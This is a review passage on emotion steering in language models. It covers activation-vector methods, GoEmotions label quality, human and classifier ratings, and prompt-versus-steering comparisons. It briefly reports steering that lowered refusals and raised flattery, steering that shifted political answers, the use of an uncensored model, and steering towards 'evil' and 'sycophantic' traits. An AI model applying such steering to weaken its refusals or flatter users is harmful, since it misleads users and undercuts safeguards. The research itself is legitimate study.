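h becomes h + λ(c) × ‖h‖ × v(e)

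If λ is 0.1 and the activations have a length of 3, the added vector has a length of 0.3. In principle, varying λ solves the problem with the shop question, because λ could be close to zero there and larger for someone in distress.

The researchers tested it on 500 questions from a Chinese counselling collection. With steering, a judge's score for emotional richness rose from 66.1 to 78.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 58.3 to 69.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, while scores for completeness hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.8 for emotional richness without steering. When a user said life felt meaningless and repetitive, the unsteered model offered a list of suggestions, while the steered one began by acknowledging how exhausting that sounded.

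These results show that the steered models did well on counselling questions, but they are weak evidence for the adaptive part, because the comparison was with no steering rather than with steering at a fixed strength. Every question came from counselling, so the test never required the network to stay neutral. Its training rewarded activations that resembled emotional ones, and nothing in that objective obviously teaches it when to avoid adding emotion.

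### Warm and cool by turns

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) steer a single neuron of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. A neuron here is one number in a layer's intermediate calculation, and this model has 294,912 of them. Chawla and Dhiman change the direction of steering between replies to make the model play a "distant crush", a fictional texting partner who is sometimes affectionate and sometimes guarded.

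To find a suitable neuron, Chawla and Dhiman wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. The guarded reply to "Can we meet again soon?" was "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." They ran the replies through the model and ranked the neurons by how much their values differed between guarded and eager replies, adjusting for how strongly each neuron affects its layer's output. This search led them to neuron 7515 in the tenth layer (which they number 9), and pushing it in the positive direction made the character more distant.

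Three model judges, unaware of the conditions, rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Single replies averaged between 1.1 and 1.2 without steering, between 1.2 and 2.0 with equal pushes on three random neurons, and between 2.6 and 3.0 with a push on neuron 7515. That push was 30% as long as the model's typical activations. A stronger push of 50% made the replies vaguer but no colder.

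They then ran six-turn conversations in which a schedule set the sign of the push for each reply. The three judges saw 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 mood changes go in the planned direction, compared with 7, 9 and 8 when a random neuron was pushed on the same schedule. Cool turns averaged about 3.3 for distance and warm turns about 1.5.

Unsteered replies already averaged about 1.6, though, so the warm push barely made the character warmer. In practice, the schedule controls coldness, and the character returns to its usual eagerness when the cold push stops. That is still useful, because the earlier cold replies stay in the conversation and could have kept the tone cold.

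The method had its own version of the shop problem. When asked "what is 9 times 6" while in character, the unsteered model answered correctly in all three trials. The model steered towards distance answered correctly in one of three, and some of its replies were "Who cares about math". A distant crush might well say that, so it is hard to tell a convincing character from a broken assistant.

The human evidence for the result is limited to one recorded reviewer, who compared pairs of replies without knowing which were steered. The reviewer picked the steered reply as more distant whenever they noticed a difference, but judged many pairs about the same. The experimenter also sets the schedule, so the character doesn't become more distant in response to something hurtful the user said. Other methods can also switch tone between turns. An operator of the Emotional Chatting Machine, for example,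 could have chosen a new emotion label for every reply.

### Has steering escaped the two charges?

Steering has made progress against rigidity, though the list of emotions is still fixed in advance. Adding an emotion requires collecting more answers and subtracting activations, but no training. The strength of steering can also be varied continuously. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steers along the axes of valence and arousal instead of using separate emotion labels. Text from three models changed steadily as the researchers moved along those axes.

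Adding a vector doesn't ensure that the emotion fits the situation. Dong and colleagues add the same vector to every question, which is the fault they found in others, and the shop example shows the result. EmoVec sensibly addresses this by adapting the vector's strength, though its test didn't include situations that call for no emotion. EmoVec's emotional answers come from an ordinary prompt that asks for the emotion, so the vector stores an effect the prompt already had, rather than an emotional manner the model lacked.

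Emotion vectors don't require anyone to label millions of replies, but they still depend on the text used to extract them, and in both methods models wrote the questions and the answers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* measures this dependence directly by extracting emotion vectors from stories written by two different models and checking whether one of the main axes matched arousal. The correlation reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus. The choice of text also mattered for Chawla and Dhiman. When they contrasted guarded replies with assistant-style replies, their search found neurons that had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk.

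An emotion vector can carry quite specific traces of the data it was extracted from. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted an anger vector from photographs of faces for Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. At one middle layer, the words this vector made more likely included Chinese terms for a suit, for father and son, and for someone's wife. At the same layer, the anger vector from written stories made words such as "angrily" and "merciless" more likely.

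Adding an emotion vector can change what a model says as well as its tone. Steering along the valence and arousal axes changed how readily the models refused requests and flattered users. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a test with a German questionnaire that helps voters choose a party. Pleasant emotions shifted Mistral-7B's answers on particular policies to the left and unpleasant ones shifted them to the right, but its ranking of the parties stayed the same. Two other models gave fixed answers to about 90% or more of the statements, so steering could change few of their answers.

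Each set of vectors is specific to the model it was extracted from, so the EmoVec study needed a separate set for each of its three models. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app don't have.

Like Dong and colleagues, the EmoVec researchers mainly compared steered models with unsteered ones. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that they didn't compare their single neuron with a personality prompt or an ordinary steering vector. The EmoVec researchers could easily have compared their vector with a prompt, because they already had the one that produced the emotional answers. If that prompt gives equally emotional replies that stay closer to the question, the vector's remaining advantages are finer control and a shorter prompt.

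## Steering built on Reddit comments and rated by human readers

Dong et al. and the EmoVec researchers extracted their vectors from text that language models wrote on request. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center instead used GoEmotions, a public collection of Reddit comments labelled by other people, and later asked 190 people to rate the steered text. The labels determine which comments go into each vector, so labelling errors can affect the steering.

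### How Google's researchers made GoEmotions

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens posted between 2005 and January 2019. They removed comments with offensive or adult terms but kept milder swearing because it is central to negative emotions. A small model trained on 2,200 labelled comments predicted the emotion of the rest, and the team removed some of the comments with the most common predicted emotions. They then randomly sampled the final 58,009 comments from those that remained.

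Eighty-two raters, all native English speakers from India, labelled the sample. They saw each comment alone, without the forum it came from or the post it answered. They chose from a list of 27 emotions the ones they thought the writer was expressing, or Neutral if they weren't sure of any. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common.

At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but this is weaker agreement than it sounds, because raters could choose several labels and some comments had five raters. At least three raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments.

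Cohen's kappa is a clearer measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Calculated from two randomly chosen ratings per comment, it was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.39 for fear, 0.34 for sadness, 0.33 for surprise, 0.31 for anger, 0.30 for joy, 0.24 for disgust and 0.10 for grief. The average over all 27 emotions is about 0.29. Raters agreed most on emotions with obvious signal words, such as "thanks" for gratitude.

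### Wrong labels and ambiguous comments

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its own workers check 1,000 random comments from the collection and reported serious errors in 308 of them (The Next Web, July 2022). The original raters had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love, and "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Surge AI blamed the errors on missing context and on raters who didn't know American slang, politics or Reddit jokes.

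The company had an interest in finding fault, but the examples are convincing. Demszky and colleagues had cited evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. That evidence came from recorded speech and doesn't show that a rater in India will recognise a Reddit joke.

Many other labels are one reasonable choice among several. Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023), in *Context Unlocks Emotions*, point out that the raters labelled "I'm not crying, you're crying" as annoyance, though it could also express sadness, grief or embarrassment. They used GPT-4 to find comments that didn't clearly convey their label, then asked people to rate the label's fit from 1 to 5. The averages for nine labels ranged from 2.4 to 3.1. When GPT-4 added a sentence or two of context, all nine rose, to between 3.0 and 3.7. Some rise was to be expected because GPT-4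 wrote the context to suit the label, but the low starting scores show how little a short comment may reveal.

A label can also mean different things in different collections. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one network with a separate output for each of three collections and ran it on the same 2,765 social media texts. The GoEmotions output marked 7.6% of them as fearful, while the output for BRIGHTER, the collection the texts came from, marked 70.8%. But the two outputs ranked the texts by fear in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), and much of the gap reflects how common the fear label is in each collection.

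Surprise is a harder case because the collections label it differently. A classifier trained on BRIGHTER scored 0.88 at separating surprised from unsurprised BRIGHTER texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One trained on GoEmotions scored 0.64 on the same texts. Öhman and Koufakou tested classifiers, not emotion vectors, but their results suggest that a surprise vector would depend more on the choice of collection than a fear vector would.

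Random labeling errors mostly shorten an emotion vector without changing its direction much, because the vector is an average. Systematic errors do change its direction, so if raters often label cheerful swearing as anger, the anger vector will also point partly toward swearing.

### From 27 labels to six

Demszky and colleagues provide a mapping from their 27 emotions to Ekman's six. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* uses it and reports these counts:

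| Emotion | GoEmotions labels it combines | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief | 19,440 |
| Neutral | neutral | 17,716 |
| Surprise | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise | 5,839 |
| Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval | 5,682 |
| Sadness | disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse, sadness | 3,622 |
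| Disgust | disgust | 881 |
| Fear | fear, nervousness | 814 |

The collection has about 24 joyful comments for every fearful one, even after its makers reduced the number of comments expressing common emotions. Some emotion groups also fit their names better than others. Thank-you notes and wishes for a better phone both count as joy, and a request for directions may count as surprise because that group includes curiosity.

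The smaller list makes classification easier. Demszky and colleagues' classifier averaged an F1 of 0.46 on all 27 emotions plus neutral and 0.64 on the six groups plus neutral. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) applies the same mapping but keeps the spread of the raters' answers for each comment, so a comment they disagreed on doesn't have to count as only one emotion.

### Subtracting the other emotions

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, call their emotion vectors style vectors, because the method also works for other styles, such as Shakespearean English. They ran about 5,000 GoEmotions comments through Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and recorded its activations as it read them. For an emotion s at layer l:

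v(s, l) = mean activations over comments labelled s − mean activations over all other comments

They added the result, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations at three middle layers while the model wrote.

Konen and colleagues also tried learning each vector by adjusting a random one up to 400 times until it made the model produce a particular sentence. This method produced only 89 usable vectors for the emotion data in about 100 hours. Recording activations took at most eight hours and worked better, so the later study used only recorded activations.

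Dong and colleagues subtract a neutral answer, and the choice of what to subtract affects how distinct the vectors are. Suppose a model has three activations that track emotion in general, unpleasantness and anger in particular, and that their averages (invented here) are:

| Comments | Emotion in general | Unpleasantness | Anger in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry | 3 | 2 | 2 |
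| Sad | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Joyful | 3 | −2 | 0 |

If a developer subtracts the neutral average, the anger vector is (3, 2, 2) and the sadness vector is (3, 2, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, so steering towards anger also pushes strongly towards sadness. If the developer instead subtracts the average of the other three rows, the vectors are (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −0.67), and the similarity falls to 0.52 because much of what all emotions share cancels out.

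The drawback is that each vector now depends on the whole list of emotions, so adding pride to the list would change the vector for anger. The balance of the data can also matter. If a developer averages all the other comments together, joyful and neutral comments make up about 70% of the comparison group for fear. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors* gives a formula that avoids this by averaging each category first and then weighting the categories equally. But the paper also states that the categories were not reweighted and that the vectors may reflect the imbalance, so it isn't clear which calculation was used.

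Dong and colleagues' paired answers also cancel most of the subject matter, but angry and grateful Reddit comments are about different things, so a style vector made from them can pick up a topic along with an emotion. Konen and colleagues saw this with a second set of vectors, made from Yelp restaurant reviews. When they steered the model towards positive reviews and asked it about a typical family day in 1980, its answer dwelt on breakfast, lunch and dinner.

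Konen and colleagues also found that steering changed the emotion of answers to 49 open prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of art, but barely affected answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*. They consider this a good thing. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' steered models often ignored the question, though the difference may come from the strength and the number of layers as much as from the vectors. Too high a strength also caused breakdowns in Konen and colleagues' experiments, where one answer, produced with a trained vector, described a fictional character by repeating the word "sadly".

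### What 190 readers saw

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* comes from the same group at the German Aerospace Center. The researchers built vectors from all 53,994 comments in the table of emotion counts and added them at every layer of a newer model with eight billion weights. They gave the model 19 writing tasks, such as a fairy tale, a letter to one's parents and the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. For each task, the model wrote one unsteered text and 42 steered ones, covering six emotions at seven strengths from 0.05 to 0.35.

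The researchers recruited 227 native English speakers through the research platform Prolific and asked them to identify the main emotion in five test passages. After removing people who failed that test or rushed, they had 190 left, ten for each task. Each participant spent about an hour rating 48 texts, with the unsteered text appearing six times. Participants rated every text from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility.

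The average ratings for the requested emotion were:

| Requested emotion | Unsteered | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |

Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, but readers clearly noticed the steering for the other five emotions. Joy started high because the model's ordinary writing is cheerful, and it peaked at 4.63 with a steering strength of 0.30.

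Comprehensibility fell as the emotion grew. These are the averages for the three emotions where the two trends are easiest to compare:

| Requested emotion | Unsteered | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
| Fear | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Anger | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |

The researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15, at which the text is almost as clear as unsteered text. In early experiments they tried strengths above 0.35, but the text was often so incoherent that they left those strengths out of the study. These numbers apply only when the vector is added at every layer.

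At a strength of 0.15, however, the emotion is weak. Texts steered towards anger scored 1.63 for both anger and joy, and texts steered towards disgust scored higher for sadness (2.17) than for disgust (1.98). Readers notice the disgust only at 0.20 or 0.25, where the text is less clear. The trade-off is better for fear. At 0.25, its score had risen by more than three points, while comprehensibility had dropped by about half a point. The researchers conclude that each emotion needs its own setting.

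The abstract makes steering at moderate strengths look more powerful than the analysis does. It reports the strongest effects for disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540), using partial eta squared, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of the variation a factor explains. In the analysis, those figures compare texts steered towards different emotions, averaged over all strengths. The figures for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. Strength had its largest effect on comprehensibility (0.488).

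### A change of story as well as tone

In the researchers' examples, steering changes the content of the answer, although they compare style to a filter that changes the phrasing and leaves the facts alone. Asked about a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon, spaghetti and board games. Steered towards anger at 0.20, it wrote about children who had to wear the same clothes every day and a mother who couldn't afford a washing machine. The sentences are calm, and the anger comes mostly from the subject matter.

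This may be right for a novelist, but a change of facts would be a serious fault in a customer service reply. The study doesn't show how often that would happen there, because its tasks were mostly creative and had no correct answers to check the output against. It also doesn't show how a steered tone holds up in a conversation, because each task was a single request.

### An uncensored model

The study used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a variant of Meta's Llama 3 whose maker tuned it to refuse less. The researchers chose it because in early tests it responded better to style vectors than the standard version, especially on emotion and style.

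The results therefore come from a model selected for being easy to steer. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* found that alignment makes the words of immoral characters less probable, and it might also weaken steering towards anger or disgust. A company that steers an ordinary chatbot might not get the same ratings at the same strengths. The researchers credit the move from Alpaca to Llama 3 with more consistent steering, but they also changed the amount of data and the number of steered layers, and no human readers rated the Alpaca texts.

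### Why surprise failed

A shortage of examples doesn't explain why steering didn't work for surprise. Surprise had seven times as many comments as fear, which had the fewest and was among the easiest emotions to steer. The researchers make the same point and leave the cause to future work.

The mix of labels in the surprise group is a plausible cause. The words that Demszky and colleagues list as most typical of curiosity include "what", "why" and "how", so a vector that averages curiosity, confusion, realization and surprise may mostly represent asking questions. Joy combines even more labels, but they are all pleasant, so readers would still recognise their average as joy.

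Readers also had trouble agreeing about surprise. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that readers gave identical ratings. For ratings averaged over ten readers, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.87 for the other five emotions and 0.28 for surprise. A single reader's ratings were not very reliable for any emotion, with values from 0.05 for surprise to 0.43 for disgust. A developer who checks a steered chatbot by reading a few replies alone could easily misjudge its tone.

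### Where the classifier and the readers differ

The researchers also scored every text with DistilRoBERTa, a standard emotion classifier. It is right 66% of the time on a balanced test where guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The classifier behind the Emotional Chatting Machine had similar accuracy, but DistilRoBERTa had no part in building the system it scored here, so scoring with it isn't circular in the same way.

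For each emotion, the researchers correlated the readers' average ratings with the classifier's average scores across the eight strengths:

| Requested emotion | Correlation between readers and classifier |
|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 0.971 |
| Joy | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 0.157 |

The average correlation is 0.776. The abstract presents it as agreement about text quality, but the figures compare ratings of emotion. Each correlation rests on only eight pairs of averages, and any two scores that rise with steering strength will correlate strongly, even if they differ on most individual texts. The table is good evidence that a classifier can show whether stronger steering produces more of an emotion, but much weaker evidence that it can replace readers for judging a particular reply.

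As steering towards anger grew stronger, the classifier's anger score rose from about 0.05 to only 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. A developer who relied on the classifier would conclude that the anger vector produced disgust. Readers also noticed disgust in those texts, but at the highest strength they rated anger higher (3.10) than disgust (2.68).

Part of this difference arises because the classifier's scores must add up to 1 across its categories, so a higher score for disgust leaves less for anger. Readers rated each emotion separately and often found a text both angry and disgusted. Steering towards disgust raised their ratings of anger from 1.00 to about 3, and steering towards fear raised their ratings of sadness. The researchers treat the classifier's narrow response as a sign that it is highly selective, but the fixed total for its scores would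 produce much the same pattern.

The classifier also gave more extreme scores than the readers did. At the highest steering strength, it scored disgust and fear at about 0.9 to 1.0, whereas readers' average ratings never exceeded 5 out of 7 for any emotion at any strength. It detected very little joy in the unsteered texts, where readers found a noticeable amount.

The automatic judge of comprehensibility was the same Llama model that wrote the texts. Its scores started to fall at about the same steering strengths as the readers' scores, so they were a useful warning that the texts were breaking down, at least in this study. The model's scores varied far less from text to text than the readers' did.

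### Steering a voice towards the wrong emotion

In the Reddit study, anger often came with disgust, which is also unpleasant. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) found a stranger mistake in speech, where a classifier on average scored voices steered towards anger as more happy than angry.

Kuli steered Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time, using 800 recordings for each emotion by ten English speakers. The vectors were the difference between emotional and neutral recordings, much as in Dong and colleagues' method, and Kuli added them at three of the model's 32 layers. The model then spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences with the words fixed, so that only the delivery could change. A speech classifier gave these average probabilities:

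| Requested emotion | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised | Real speech in the requested emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 | – |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.717 |
| Happy | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.633 |
| Sad | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 | 0.448 |
| Surprised | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.458 |

Requests for anger and surprise both produced speech that scored higher for happiness than for the requested emotion. This also happened when Moshi chose its own words in a conversation. Steering the model in four random directions hardly changed the scores, so the shift towards happiness came from the vectors.

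A simple classifier trained on Moshi's activations could distinguish angry, happy and surprised recordings 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but averaging the activations into vectors lost the information that separated these emotions. Kuli built each vector twice, from different halves of the speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between an anger vector and a surprise vector. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were nearly interchangeable, probably because all three emotions involve high arousal. The sadness vector was very different from these, and sadness was the only emotion that steering reliably produced.

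If the vector for one emotion is about as close to another emotion's vector as to a second vector for the first emotion, steering is likely to confuse the two emotions. A developer can check this before generating any speech, which is the most useful practical result of the study.

Kuli then tried removing what the vectors had in common. On a smaller set of sentences, removing half of the shared direction raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and cut the happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162. The speech also became easier to transcribe. Removing all of it reduced anger to 0.016, so the shared part also contributed much of what made the voice sound angry. Surprise still failed no matter how much was removed. Subtracting the average of the other emotions, as Konen and colleagues do, also removes part of what emotions share and might help too, but Kuli did not test it.

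When Kuli had Moshi reproduce real angry recordings without any steering, the anger score dropped from 0.791 to 0.315. This suggests that the model can't fully render an angry voice, and that this limit, rather than the vector, explains some of the missing anger. The surprise score fell less in the same test, from 0.593 to 0.459, so the vector is the more likely cause of the missing surprise.

No human listeners took part, and every score came from one classifier that labels silence as sad. For that reason, Kuli excluded steered clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice, but did not filter the real recordings in the same way. This may explain why steered sad speech scored higher than real sad speech, at 0.650 against 0.448. Another set of real sad recordings, which was filtered, scored 0.720. Steering also made the speech harder to understand. A transcription program got 24% of the words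 wrong without steering and 72% wrong with steering towards surprise, so the words would often have been unclear even when the emotion was correct.

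## Prompting and steering tested on the same tasks

Dong and colleagues and the EmoVec paper mainly compared steered models with unsteered ones, so their results don't show how much steering adds to a simple request in the prompt. Five other studies tested steering and prompting side by side.

### Six emotions on one task

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* compares three methods on the same task. GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 everyday scenarios, such as running a brainstorming session, and gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome without using emotional words. For each method, a model responded to all 480 outcomes in each of six emotions, giving 2,880 replies. GPT-4o-mini also judged, yes or no, whether the tone of each reply matched the requested emotion.

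The prompting method used the system prompt "Always reply in anger", or its equivalent for another emotion, with a limit of two sentences. The steering method dropped that instruction and added an emotion vector to the last token of the user's message, at ten middle layers in the case of Llama. The third method adjusted a few hundred selected parts of the network, which the researchers call an emotion circuit. These are the percentages of matching replies on a fresh set of scenarios:

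| Emotion | Llama 3.2 3B, prompt | Llama, vector | Llama, circuit | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt | Qwen, vector | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
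| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 98.96 | 91.22 | 99.65 | 91.7 | 32.5 | 66.2 |

The abstract reports the Llama result, where the circuit comes first. On Qwen, the prompt beats both other methods by a wide margin.

### How the researchers find a circuit

The researchers ran the model on each outcome under all six emotion prompts, recorded the activations just before each reply, and subtracted the average of the six from each. They averaged the results over many outcomes to get a direction for each emotion at each layer. They then looked for the parts of the network that push the activations along these directions.

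A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to an emotion is therefore its activity times the dot product of that list with the emotion direction. In an invented example with only two activations, the direction for anger is (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with an activity of 3 whose list is (0.2, 0.5) contributes 3 × 0.52 = 1.56. A neuron with an activity of 10 whose list is (0.8, −0.6) contributes nothing, because the dot product is 0.

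The results for attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer, are less clear-cut. The researchers switched them off one at a time and measured how far the activations moved back along the emotion direction.

The researchers also nudged each layer's attention and neuron stages separately to see which had the most influence on the final activations. Llama has 56 such stages, and the researchers chose 560 components in all, an average of ten per stage, with more from the influential stages. To produce anger without a prompt, they added to each chosen component its average difference under the anger prompt.

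There is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. Switching off the top two in each layer of Qwen lowered the emotion score by 71 to 200 points, depending on the emotion, while switching off two random ones lowered it by 0.3. The evidence for the attention heads is weaker. Removing one random head per layer of Qwen lowered the score by 129 points. For every emotion except surprise, that was a bigger drop than removing the top-ranked head caused, so any damage to attention apparently disturbs the score. But boosting the chosen heads raised the score far more than boosting random ones.

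### What a 99% score leaves to compare

On Llama, the prompt failed on 30 of the 2,880 replies and the circuit on 10. A judge that errs once in a hundred replies could produce a gap of that size, so the test can't show which of the two is better. It does show that the ordinary vector is worse, and surprise accounts for about five of the 7.7 points between the vector and the prompt. (Surprise was also the emotion that steering failed to convey to the 190 readers in the German study.)

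The judge assessed only tone, so a furious reply that never mentioned the brainstorming session would have passed. Its yes-or-no verdicts also don't show whether a reply was mildly irritated or enraged. Once every method produces the right emotion, a developer would want to know whether the replies stay on topic and how strong the emotion is.

The researchers take spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" as a sign that the circuit generates emotion from within rather than following a cue. But the amounts the researchers add come from prompted replies, so the circuit may only be reproducing the prompt's effect. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the test scenarios by the same procedure as the originals, so they are a weak check on whether the results depend on the dataset.

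The researchers attribute Qwen's result to safety training, which they think makes the model resist negative emotions. Their own table weakens that explanation, because Qwen wrote angry replies 96% of the time when asked, and the circuit made it express disgust every time. A steering strength or choice of layers that doesn't suit Qwen is at least as likely a cause.

The circuit's success on Qwen also depended on the situation. It produced sadness after 96% of the bad outcomes and 32% of the good ones, and happiness after all of the good outcomes and 60% of the bad ones. The Emotional Chatting Machine had similar trouble expressing emotions that didn't fit the message.

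### From a mood to a single word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested requests at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* In their sentiment category, the broadest request asks for enthusiasm, the next for enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific for the word "hooray". The benchmark also covers personality, features of language and reasoning.

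They compared a plain instruction, an instruction with three pairs of sample answers, and several kinds of steering at one layer. One vector was the difference between average activations, as in Dong and colleagues' method. Another, called RePS, came from training on 70 pairs of good and bad answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the requested quality, for following the user's question and for fluency, and the harmonic mean combined the three. These are the combined scores for sentiment:

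| Model and method | Broad mood | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction with examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, difference vector | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction | 2.94 | 3.03 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction with examples | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.03 |
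| Qwen2.5 7B, difference vector | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained vector | 2.76 | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 3.34 | 3.09 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction with examples | 3.54 | 3.42 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference vector | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained vector | 2.78 | 2.73 | 0.78 |

Xu and colleagues write that steering can match or beat prompting on broad requests. This is true for some of their categories, but for sentiment only on Gemma, where the trained vector matches prompting overall. Gemma conveyed the mood more strongly when steered with the vector than when prompted with examples (3.27 against 2.97), but it answered the question less well (3.41 against 3.93).

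The difference vector scores almost zero on exact wording. The researchers chose each steering strength by testing several on a few validation questions. In 18 of the 24 sentiment cases at this level, they chose 1, the lowest value chosen in any case, which suggests that no strength worked. The model can copy the word "hooray" from a prompt, but a vector that pushes every token equally can't specify that a word should appear once.

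The middle column matters more for emotional tone, since few people would steer a chatbot just to make it say a word like "hooray". In that column, the best vector scores 0.7 to 0.8 points below the best prompt on all three models. Human ratings correlated at 0.86 with 432 of the judge's scores for the requested quality, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain gaps that large. All the questions were single-turn, so the comparison leaves out the drift that affects prompts over long conversations.

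### Where in a sentence a prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why steering usually loses and measured what a prompt does to the activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, then ran the same reply through the model with the instruction removed. For each token i of the reply:

Δ_i = h_i(with the instruction) − h_i(without it)

The difference acts like a steering vector that the model computes itself, but its size varies greatly from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. When the model was instructed to be sycophantic, the difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, and close to zero at many other tokens.

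Their replacement estimates the right amount from the activations themselves:

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

h becomes h + α × λ(h) × v

Here w, b and the vector v come from training, and α is the overall strength. If w · h + b is 2.5 at a full stop, the push there is 2.5 times v. If it is −0.8 at the next "the", there is no push. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones, using only replies where the prompt worked and the text was coherent.

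Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), none of which is an emotion. For a fair comparison, they set the strength so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. Model judges then scored how far the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
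| Trained constant push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained varying push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained varying push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the push helps a lot when steering acts at one layer. It makes little difference when steering acts at all layers, and a constant push does better on the smallest model. Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest that this is because later layers partly correct a constant push and move its effect to the tokens where a prompt would have acted. Most of the gain over the difference vector, which most emotion studies use, therefore comes from training the vector and steering at every layer.

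Prompting and steering can also be combined. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed formatting instructions such as writing without commas 72.5% of the time when prompted. Adding steering at one layer, with varying strength, raised that to 89.8% but lowered coherence from 84.6 to 82.2. For emotion, this would mean stating the tone in the prompt and strengthening it with a vector, which this study did not test.

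### A test that prompting lost

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking. They cut neutral texts in half and had a model continue them in a fearful or sad direction. A classifier scored how much the emotion had increased. Steering every token increased it more than prompting did, and so did steering only selected tokens, unless very few were selected.

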